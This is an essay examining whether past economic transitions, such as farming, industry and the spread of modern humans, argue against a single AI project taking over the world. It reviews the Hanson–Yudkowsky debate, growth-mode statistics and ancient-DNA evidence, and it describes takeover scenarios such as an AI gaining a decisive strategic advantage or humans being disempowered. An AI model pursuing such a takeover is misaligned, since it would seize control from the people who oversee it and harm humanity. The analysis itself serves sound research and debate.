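# Do past economic revolutions show that no single AI project will take over?

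## The argument and the claim it opposes

In a takeover by a single AI project, one organisation builds an AI system that improves so fast that, within weeks or months, the system or its makers can control the world. Writers on AI risk often call this "foom", or a local intelligence explosion. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that economic history makes it unlikely. World economic growth has sped up enormously a few times, most recently with the rise of industry, and on his reading the first groups to grow faster gained less each time. If AI brings the next speed-up, he expects many parties to grow rich from it, some more than others, but none to control the world.

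A project here means a firm, laboratory or state programme that builds advanced AI under one command. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, describes how one might take over. A small team starts with an AI and resources that are tiny on a world scale. It finds a large improvement to the system's basic design, and the improved system helps it find several more in quick succession. Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less over the same period. The system comes to outperform the rest of the world combined at one key task, such as stealing resources or innovating, and uses that advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy. In Hanson's description, the whole process takes between hours and months. He compares the advantage to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also had everything else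 it needed to take over the world with the bomb.

One can believe that machines will soon be far smarter than people, and that a world full of them will grow much faster than ours, without believing that a single AI project will take over. Believing in a takeover also means believing that a team that starts small could become better at improving its AI than everyone else combined.

Hanson's main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The two debated the question from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and their posts became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Since then, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed Yudkowsky's scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson has returned to it in posts, which Hanania lists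 up to 2022 in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, has asked whether a whole country could do what Yudkowsky fears a single project will do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differ less over speed than they may seem to. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson agreed that growth could become very fast on a world scale, and said that the issue was how local it would be. Yudkowsky's argument did not require a takeover within a week. He wrote in 2008 that it would hold just as well if the process took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

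The motion for the 2011 debate is probably the most exact wording of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about. Compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, it ran, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. (The audience moved from 45–40 in favour to 33–32 against, with many more people undecided at the end. Hanson attached little weight to the result, since contrarians usually win such votes.)

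### Hanson's premises

Hanson made his case in two posts on consecutive days in June 2008, *History of Transition Inequality* and *Outside View of Singularity*. His argument has the following steps.

1. Growth has jumped a few times. For long periods total output grows at a roughly steady exponential rate (a growth mode), and then a comparatively short transition carries the world into a much faster mode. Hanson counts perhaps four transitions: the arrivals of animal brains, of humans, of farming and of industry.
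2. Each time, the groups that adopted the new mode early gained on those that did not.
3. Their advantage shrank from one transition to the next. Early humans replaced almost all their rivals, while farming and industry left the latecomers more and more room.
4. The next transition should therefore bring "only a moderate amount of inequality", and in particular no AI that takes over the world from somebody's basement.

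Hanson suggests three causes for the shrinkage in step 3: fewer human generations per doubling of the economy, easier sharing of information, and regions that depend more on one another.

His argument also depends on the claim that an AI takeover would be a sudden, large and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity, and so should be compared with earlier events that had that result. He mostly took this for granted in June 2008 and defended it in 2013. Someone who rejects it can accept steps 1 to 3 and still worry about a takeover, because step 4 no longer follows. Yudkowsky rejects it. He thinks the better precedents are the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, and in both the winner took nearly everything.

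Hanson called the pattern a "useful, if weak" prior in 2013, a prior being the estimate one starts from before looking at the particulars. In 2008 he put the chance that the historical growth series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Yet he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. Hanson's two estimates are compatible, because most ways for the pattern to break do not involve one machine taking over. But a weak prior drawn from a few events cannot by itself justify an estimate below 1%, so Hanson also relies on a separate view about innovation. He holds that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a team with a few brilliant insights does not get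 very far ahead.

His example is Douglas Engelbart, the American computer pioneer. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team's whole strategy was to build tools that would help it build better tools. Few groups seem to have had a longer head start on a more general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky replies that a human team with better tools gets far less feedback from its own improvements than a mind that can redesign itself. The dispute therefore returns to whether AI is comparable to the earlier cases.

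A companion premise is that no state or firm is known to have produced most of the world's output. This is logically independent of the four steps. Early movers could have gained less each time even if some ancient empire had once produced most of the world's output, and they could have gained more each time without any of them producing that much. Hanson gave a reason to expect such a limit for firms in a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation. He argued that new techniques have a narrow range of uses, so a firm can make dramatic gains in its own industry without outcompeting every other firm. Google's software, for example, gave it a significant advantage in its field, but the advance was small next to the world economy. The natural objection is that intelligence is useful in every industry at once. Hanson's answer is that intelligence, much like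 the economy, is probably fragmented into many separate abilities that nobody can improve all at once. The history of firms provides no direct evidence on whether intelligence is fragmented in this way.

### Outside and inside views

Hanson calls his method the outside view, a term he takes from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. It means looking at how similar cases turned out and setting aside the details of the case at hand. Someone taking the inside view would instead work through those details, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events.

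The LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* illustrates the difference with Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. A student with a new essay to write could add up the days needed for reading and drafting and conclude that she can realistically finish 10 days early, or she could look at how the last group did and expect to finish 1 day early. The earlier essays are her reference class, the set of past cases she treats as similar enough to learn from. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set, such as the share of students who finished more than a week early.

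In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson complained that almost all writing about advanced AI took the inside view, and that people who reason through a long chain of details forget how quickly errors accumulate. He expected readers to argue that AI was an exception, as others had argued that the old rules did not apply to dot-com companies. He recommended "a wary open mind" about such arguments.

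Forecasting from past cases is easier for the student than for Hanson, though. The student has many similar essays to go on, and nobody disputes what counts as finishing one, while Hanson has three or four transitions spread over some 600 million years. Yudkowsky had already objected to stretching the outside view this way in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message from October 2005. He reserves the term for cases where one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing, and he regards choosing analogies to support a thesis as a different activity.

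### A project, a country, or the machines

People who argue about AI takeover can have different outcomes in mind. One project might capture most of the gains, one country or bloc might capture them, or AI systems might collectively displace humans, with no single winner among the machines or their owners. Hanson's premises are more relevant to some of these outcomes than to others.

Past economic revolutions are directly relevant to whether one AI project could take over, because they show how much of a new economy the earliest adopters ended up holding. A single project would be about the narrowest possible group of early adopters.

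The same history is much less reassuring about countries and blocs. Hanson himself notes that Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more substantially relative to outsiders. If that happened again, no firm would be in charge of the world, but one region could still end up far ahead of the others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will lead to a second Great Divergence. Historians use that name for the gap that opened between the industrialising countries and the rest. Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it produces more than half. Davidson thinks a bloc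 of that size could eventually outgrow everyone else if it kept its technology from spreading, which he expects to be hard. He thinks a single company is less likely to do this, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

The premises hardly address the possibility of collective displacement. Yudkowsky raised it in his closing remarks in 2011, saying that even if the process is spread across the whole world, it leaves behind the people whose biological brains nobody can upgrade. Hanson does not really deny this. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), he forecast that once machines could do most tasks, human labour would no longer earn most income and people would have to live on what they owned, though a small share of such fast-growing wealth would be enough to live comfortably. In 2017 he compared losing control over the future to what every generation goes through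 as its successors take over, and doubted that the problem was worth solving.

The evidence on farming and industry compares groups of humans with one another. People in either group could learn the new methods, marry into the other group, or work for it. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that farming put nobody out of work and that workers displaced by industry could move to other parts of the economy, whereas AI might take over most of the economy. Only the arrival of humans involved different kinds of mind, and Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that it went badly for the chimpanzees. Hanson's explanation is that chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to share in the gains. The history of farming and industry does not show whether people could do either with advanced AI.

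### Output share and control

Bostrom calls what the winner would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. This kind of control is different from a share of world output, which is the fraction of the world's goods and services that a group produces, and having a lot of one does not guarantee the other.

A group can gain control while producing very little. In the theft version of Hanson's scenario, it doesn't need to produce anything, and the atomic bomb he mentions could let its owner coerce much larger economies. Forethought therefore treats military dominance and economic growth as separate routes to a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson chose to study growth because a country could grow without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

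Wealth can also fail to secure control. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) gives the example of landowners before the Industrial Revolution, when capital meant farmland. They lost control as industry changed what counted as capital. If the comparison holds, people who own shares and buildings when advanced AI arrives may stay comfortable for a while but have little say in what happens next. This is a problem for Hanson's expectation that humans could live off their property, because they would need someone to keep enforcing their title to it.

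Even output can be hard to assign to a country. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to make robots in German factories with the machines they already have. If one American company sells the instructions, it may take most of the profit, but the German firms may keep it if several American companies compete. He leaves open whether American companies could later buy up the factories or tell their AIs not to help anyone copy the technology. National output statistics would look much the same at first in all of these cases.

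Hanson also changes his measure. When arguing with Yudkowsky, he measured an AI's capability by "something like economic product" because he considered it the simplest overall metric. But in *History of Transition Inequality*, his evidence for a shrinking advantage is mainly a count of descendants, and he notes there that Western Europeans gained more from industry in GDP than in population. One reader replied that the inequality that matters is inequality of power, "as vague as that is". That vagueness is a drawback, since nobody has data on power going back to the first farmers. Still, a count of descendants doesn't capture the fact that European governments ruled much of Africa and Asia in 1900.

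## How the growth record is measured

Hanson compares the winners of successive transitions, which requires that there were separate transitions. His evidence for them is statistical. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he assembled a series of world output going back two million years and fitted it with a handful of growth modes.

### Two million years of output

Economists have direct estimates of world output for only the last century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated output from population. Output is the number of people times income per head, and for most of history most people lived close to subsistence. De Long assumed that slightly better-off populations grow slightly faster, so he inferred income per head from the population growth rate, using a linear relation between the two. Hanson expresses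 output as the number of people it could support at subsistence, so a world of 4 million people living at subsistence has an output of 4 million.

De Long's population figures from 10,000 BC onward came from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and his three earlier figures came from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two others. John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that there were about 10,000 people around 2 million BC, and Kenneth Weiss had calculated in 1984 that there were about half a million in 750,000 BC. Hanson's finished series has 54 points, but only these two fall before 10,000 BC, a stretch that makes up more than 99% of the period.

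### Adding and combining modes

Hanson's simpler model supposes that several processes have been growing side by side, each with its own doubling time (the years it takes to double), and that world output is their total:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + c₄·2^(t/D₄)

Y(t) is world output in year t. Each D is the doubling time of one process, and each c is the size of that process in year 0, an arbitrary starting date. A process with a tiny c and a short D makes no visible difference for a very long time, then overtakes the others within a few of its own doublings. From then on, the whole economy grows at roughly the rate of that process. Hanson chose the eight numbers that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1990.

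The sum fits well, with an average error of 1.8%, but one of its four terms is hard to interpret. It doubles every 58 years and dominates only from 1730 to 1903. Hanson thought it was there merely to slow down the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt. So he tried a second model, using a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination. For an old mode of size x and a new mode of size y, it is

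C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where C is their combined output and a is a number fitted separately for each transition. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. For other values, it helps to look at growth rates. The combined economy grows at a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). With a large a, that weight jumps from almost nothing to almost everything as y passes x. With an a near zero, it creeps upwards over many doublings.

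Hanson prefers the CES version, which needs only three modes. It has as many free parameters as the four-term sum and a slightly smaller average error, 1.7%.

| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth of world output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings (about 480-fold) |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings (about 190-fold) |
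| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 doublings so far (about 590-fold) |
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.7 doublings |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 doublings |
| Sum | (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 doublings |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 doublings so far |

The dates mark when a mode's term became the largest, which can be long after the first farm or factory. So industry can have a start date of 2020 even though it had already multiplied world output several hundred times by 2000.

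Hanson's fitted value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. With those values, the weight on farming rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, only 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to the 2230s. That is fewer years, but it is nearly half of the farming economy's doubling time, so the transition to industry is more gradual relative to the economy it replaces.

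Hanson explains the difference by how the modes affected each other. If *a* is above 1, the new mode mostly substitutes for the old one, as when farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. If *a* is below 1, the two are complements, so growth in one makes the other more useful. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology was often used on farms. If this is right, it would help explain why latecomers did better out of industry than out of farming, since they still had something the new economy could use. But *a* describes world totals, which are compatible with very different divisions of the gains.

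The labels are also hard to take literally. Farming in the ordinary sense was a small part of the world economy long before 2020, so much of the non-farm economy has to count as "old". Hanson therefore looked for things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He tentatively suggested that the real novelty was a network of specialists creating and spreading knowledge.

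### From six years to two weeks

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. In the CES model, farming's doubling time was shorter than hunting's by a factor of about 250 (7.9 halvings), and industry's was shorter than farming's by a factor of about 145 (7.2 halvings). He gets a third figure, 7.3 halvings, by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Halving industry's doubling time of 6.3 years 7.2, 7.3 or 7.9 times gives a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks for the next mode.

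His other publications give different figures, mostly because they start from a different model or a different doubling time for industry.

- In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, announced a doubling time of between one month and four years. The four-term sum gives nearly the same range, 0.05 to 4 years, because the unnamed 58-year term splits the rise of industry into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15-fold and 4-fold.
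- The CES model has no such term, so its range is far narrower. The abstract of the May 2000 draft speaks of weeks, and that of the final version, which Hanson dated December 2000, of days. His popular essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which a blog reposted in 2006, has "between seven and sixteen days".
- In IEEE Spectrum in 2008 he applied a speed-up of 60- to 250-fold to an economy that doubles "in 15 years or so" and arrived at a week to a month. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, though, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. His range fits the 6.3-year figure much better.

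The choice between doubling times of 15 and 6.3 years matters a good deal. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, but Hanson infers that it is heading toward that rate because his CES model treats the present as the middle of a long transition. For 2000, the model gives industry a weight of about 45% and implies that world output was doubling about every 14 years, close to what economists observed. But it also predicts that growth would keep accelerating, with output rising about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that output only doubled in that period. De Long's series includes an upward adjustment for better and more varied goods, and extending that adjustment at its average rate would raise the figure to perhaps 2.3-fold. That is close to the 2.4-fold increase that a steady 15-year doubling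 time implies, but below the CES model's 2.7-fold.

Hanson ran a similar check himself, refitting both models to the data up to 1900. The sum model forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth in his series was 37-fold. The CES model forecast 22-fold growth because it put the changeover to industry around 2060. It still estimated nearly the same final doubling time, 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that growth rates are easier to estimate than dates. But the model he prefers has forecast too little growth for one period and too much for another.

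Even a doubling time of three months would be a huge break from business as usual. In Hanson's essay the world economy grows 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. His 2000 paper also mentions formal models of machines replacing most human labour, in which doubling times fall to "a year or so, or even much less". But the precision of the two-week figure deserves little trust, because it depends on three ratios happening to be close together, and one of those compares the size of brains with the size of an economy.

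### Modes or one curve

The prehistoric data are even weaker than Hanson's complaint about Deevey suggests. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, checked the two estimates that replace Deevey's. The genetic evidence concerns only the breeding population from which people today descend, and the total number of humans alive may have been much larger. Weiss's calculation seems to contain an arithmetic error. Multiplying the area he assumed by the density he assumed gives 9.65 million people, about twenty times the half million he printed. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss said he supposed there was an error. Nearly 10 million people in 750,000 BC would be more than the 4 million or so whom Hanson counts at the start of farming, so the two figures cannot both fit a hunting mode that grew steadily.

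De Long's method also has problems in better-documented periods. He estimated the relation between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when incomes were moving away from subsistence, and applied it to earlier millennia, when they were not. His method shows income per head rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000. Angus Maddison, the leading compiler of such figures, later estimated that it fell slightly.

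What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. The datasets rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. The stated margin of error in one widely used database is 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

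Hanson has proposed tests that do not depend on these totals. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he says his model requires human capacities to have grown fairly smoothly through the whole forager era. There should have been no revolution comparable to farming or industry around 50,000 years ago, when many archaeologists once thought modern behaviour had suddenly appeared. He also expects the change from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the change from farming to industry, with growth speeding up gradually between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. In support, he cites archaeological reports of stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years older than researchers had thought, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages.

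These finds count against a revolution 50,000 years ago. They give less support to the idea of separate growth modes because, according to the report Hanson quotes, many archaeologists now attribute apparent "revolutions" to gaps in the record or to changing conditions. Hanson's test also contradicts his own fit. In the 2000 paper, farming takes over in a couple of thousand years, far more sharply than industry did, while the test assumes a change lasting some 95,000 years. Hanson may have changed his mind about the farming transition. If so, he should also drop the fitted value of a for farming and the story about substitution that goes with it.

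The main rival to separate modes is a single curve that has been bending upwards all along. Roodman's version starts from the equation

growth rate = s·yᴮ

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger, which economists call superexponential growth. There is a standard reason to expect this. More people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once somebody has it, and the extra output feeds more people. Roodman adds random shocks that carry forward, so that an epidemic in one century can delay everything that follows.

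Roodman fits this model to output since 10,000 BC and estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Most of the recorded values fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. On suitable logarithmic scales, the record is close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". If the curve is extended forwards, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either speed up greatly or collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite. Curves of this kind have a poor record as literal forecasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

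Hanson considered a single curve in 2000 and rejected it because its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his modes. But his models have eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has three, so we would expect them to fit better. Roodman raises a deeper objection in the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's critique of the single curve. Roodman argues that any shape can be made to "fit" unless one specifies how the errors should behave, which Hanson never did.

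Roodman's own test nevertheless gives Hanson some support. When fitted only to data up to 1700, the single curve puts the chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level at about one in ten. That is mild evidence of a separate jump, and Roodman accepts that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

Garfinkel leans towards episodes because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to him to have grown so differently. When he fitted population growth up to 1700, he could not rule out a B of zero, though he thinks the data are too poor for this to mean much. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the same discussion that growth must have sped up within the farming era. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate from 10,000 BC to the year 1 would have produced about 13,000-fold growth, which nobody believes. This is a good argument against steady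 growth since 10,000 BC, but a weaker one against Hanson's fit, in which farming takes over only around 4856 BC, because the same rate over that shorter span gives about hundredfold growth. The argument also depends on the estimate for the year 1. Christiano notes that if the economy had only doubled between then and 1700, the implied growth over the earlier ten thousand years would also be about a hundredfold.

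Recent growth doesn't fit the single curve well either. Davidson (2021) writes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world growth accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. He attributes the change to the demographic transition. Once richer people stopped having more children, extra output no longer led to extra people, and the feedback stopped.

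Growth may fall short of even a constant percentage rate. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grows by a steady percentage each year. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that it grows by a steady amount instead. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since, so growth began at 2.5% a year and had fallen to about 1% after 60 years. In a panel of 23 countries, this additive model predicts better for most, and the usual model's ten-year forecast errors are 30% to 60% larger.

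This evidence fits neither side's account well. Hanson's modes grow exponentially, but productivity in the best-measured part of the industrial era appears not to. World output can still look exponential, because it also depends on the growth of labour and capital and on poorer countries catching up. A curve that bends upwards everywhere fits the productivity record even less well. But Jones and colleagues also find breaks. In the United States the yearly increment in productivity more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, and they report that increments rise during industrial revolutions. That looks like a series of episodes, though growth between the breaks is linear, and Hanson's list has no break around 1930.

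Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that explosive growth this century is plausible whether past growth is read as a series of modes or as a single curve, and that the truth may be a mixture. The choice matters more for Hanson's argument against a takeover. He says that early movers gained less in each successive transition, a comparison that requires the transitions to be separate.

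If growth has been speeding up all along, Hanson loses his reason for choosing farming and industry. He leaves out fire, writing and computers because none of them changed the basic rate of growth, but a continuous acceleration has no such dividing line. One could still compare farming with industry, since both happened whatever the world totals look like, but they would be two well-known stretches of a continuous process. Other people could choose different stretches and perhaps find a different trend in who gained. A continuous acceleration might even favour whoever is furthest ahead.

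## Who gained when humans spread and when farming began

*Homo sapiens* spread across the world, and some of them started to farm, whatever the true shape of the growth curve. Hanson's claim that early movers gained less each time depends on what happened to everybody else, and in 2008 he had little evidence about this for prehistory. Geneticists have since recovered DNA from thousands of prehistoric people and can now estimate how much of a later population's ancestry came from newcomers with an advantage and how much from the people already living there.

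Ancestry is a rough but reasonable proxy for share of world output in these periods, because if nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, a group with nine-tenths of the people had about nine-tenths of the output. It is a poor guide to power, though, because the genetic record looks the same whether a forager married into a farming village or arrived there as a captive.

### The end of the Neanderthals and Denisovans

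Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) reached Europe from Africa more than 45,000 years ago, and the last Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) puts the overlap in Europe at 5,000 years or more.

Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, and people with ancestors from outside Africa still get between 1% and 3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. Geneticists date the mixing by the length of the inherited stretches of DNA. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and each later generation breaks them into shorter pieces. Sümer and colleagues applied this method to a man who lived at Ranis, in what is now Germany, between 43,400 and 46,600 years ago. The length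 of his Neanderthal segments implies that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations before him. At 29 years per generation, that puts it between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago.

Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, compared about 300 genomes, 59 of them ancient, and also found a single shared episode of interbreeding with Neanderthals. They estimate that it began some 50,000 years ago and lasted about 7,000 years, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024).

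The surviving 1–3% Neanderthal ancestry probably understates how many Neanderthals joined modern human groups. Large regions of the modern genome contain no Neanderthal DNA, and most of these gaps formed within about 80 generations of the mixing. Natural selection seems to have removed many Neanderthal variants quickly because they were harmful to people with mostly modern ancestry.

The last Neanderthals do not seem to have been dying out from inbreeding. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. These Neanderthals lacked the signs of mating between close relatives that earlier work had found in the Altai mountains of Siberia, and harmful mutations had not built up over time. This weakens an explanation in which modern humans hardly mattered, though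 it doesn't prove that they drove the Neanderthals out, since a changing climate or bad luck could also wipe out a small population.

The Denisovans, known mainly from DNA and a few bones, lived further east. *Human Genetic Research in Wallacea and Sahul* puts their share of people's DNA at about 2–6% in populations east of Wallace's Line, a biological boundary running through Indonesia, and at trace levels in South and East Asia. The Ayta of the Philippines have the most, 30–40% more than Papuans, according to *The Peopling and Migration History of the Natives in Peninsular Malaysia*. Modern humans apparently interbred with several Denisovan groups on different islands. *Introgressed mitochondrial fragments from archaic hominins alter nuclear genome function* dates the interbreeding to between 44,000 and 54,000 years ago, but nobody knows when the last Denisovans died. *Homo floresiensis*,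 a small-bodied species on the Indonesian island of Flores, had also vanished by about 50,000 years ago, and nobody has found any trace of it in living people's DNA.

These replacements don't fit well into Hanson's list of transitions. He dates the arrival of humans to about 2 million years ago, but the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated only about 500,000 years ago. Neanderthals therefore descended from those first humans just as we did, and modern humans replaced them in the middle of the hunting era. At Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years, the world economy would have grown by about 2% during the 7,000 years in which the two groups mixed.

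This is a problem for Hanson's argument, which assumes that an AI takeover would belong in the same class as the great accelerations in growth. Modern humans took over a whole continent, but the growth record shows no sign of it. Growth did speed up 2 million years ago, on Hanson's account, but what happened then is much harder to establish. No human DNA survives from that time, and there are too few fossils to show how many groups shared in the gains.

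### Species, populations and bands

If we count by species, *Homo sapiens* got nearly all of the gains. Every other kind of human is extinct, and even in New Guinea and the Philippines, these other humans account for no more than about a tenth of anyone's ancestry.

Modern humans won as a species, but most of the bands or tribes that first moved into Neanderthal territory left few or no descendants. The people at Ranis belonged to one of the earliest groups of modern humans known in Europe. Sümer and colleagues sequenced six of them, along with an individual from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, 230 km away, who was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of the six. From the amount of inbreeding, they estimate a breeding population of about 300. That population died out and left no detectable descendants. A person who lived at Ust'-Ishim in Siberia about 44,000 years ago and another who lived at Oase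 in Romania about 40,000 years ago also belonged to groups that contributed little or nothing to later populations. Before Ranis, researchers had genomes from five sites with modern humans older than 40,000 years, and only the one from Tianyuan in China came from a population with a substantial legacy.

At a level in between, one population's descendants ended up with almost all of the world outside Africa. Everyone outside Africa carries Neanderthal DNA from the same episode of mixing, so their ancestors must still have formed a single population 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found remains of other modern humans who left Africa earlier, but these belonged to different populations and seem to have contributed little ancestry to people today. This is close to capture again, although the population had begun to split up by the time its descendants spread across those lands,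 and the branches went on to compete with one another.

An AI laboratory under one command is more like a band of early humans than like the whole species, because a band, unlike a species, can make a plan and carry it out together. As far as anyone can tell, no band ever controlled much more than its own hunting grounds.

### Yudkowsky's two takeovers

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson offered Engelbart's team as an example of a head start that led nowhere. Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred", and added that he did not mean farming or industry. He thought farming set too low a standard.

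*The First World Takeover* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the origin of life as the first takeover and the start of cumulative search. Before then, a star that burned longer than its neighbours did not make the next star burn longer, so for billions of years nothing built on earlier success. Then a molecule, or a cycle of chemicals, began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of which made them better at copying themselves, and these better versions became the starting point for further errors.

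Yudkowsky stresses that the mass of the early replicators hardly mattered. A single mountain would have outweighed all of them. Replacing several tons of them with a few modern cells would have reduced the total mass of life, but it would have moved evolution ahead by billions of years, and the lost mass would have returned within a handful of doublings. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a project's share of world output just before a takeover would be very weak evidence about its chances.

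The second takeover is the arrival of human minds, which moved the search from genes to ideas. Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about it. The sceptic says that chimpanzees share most of their genome with the early humans, so they should be nearly as good at trading ideas. He adds that even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, humans should still gain by trading with them. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can give back is worth.

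Hanson accepts most of this history. He agrees that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. His explanation is that useful genes could not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, so the new brains could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also travel by imitation and conversation. Hanson therefore asks what would stop innovations from travelling between AIs. Yudkowsky answers that a human cannot simply install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson asks in reply why the first AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the other AIs.

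The two sides are partly talking about different losers. Yudkowsky's precedents support the worry that humans will fare badly if they cannot copy what AIs can do. The precedents give less support to the prediction that one AI project will beat the others, because rival AIs might be able to copy each other.

The Neanderthals are a harder case for Hanson than the chimpanzees. They could have children with modern humans, and the two lived on the same continent for thousands of years. Their technology was similar enough that archaeologists still argue over which of them made several styles of stone tool. Hanson could say that differences in language and mind kept most ideas from crossing, and nobody can rule that out. But if those differences were enough to shut the Neanderthals out, being able to copy only some of the leader's methods is not much protection.

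Yudkowsky's examples also have a weakness as precedents for a takeover by a single project. The descendants of the first replicator include bacteria, oak trees and squirrels, which compete with and eat one another. The descendants of the first modern humans have fought each other throughout recorded history. Yudkowsky himself observed that competitors who divide and differentiate as they succeed are more likely to produce a clade, a branching family of descendants, and both of his takeovers produced one. For one AI project's takeover to last, the copies and successors of the original system would have to stay under one command, and nothing like that happened in either example.

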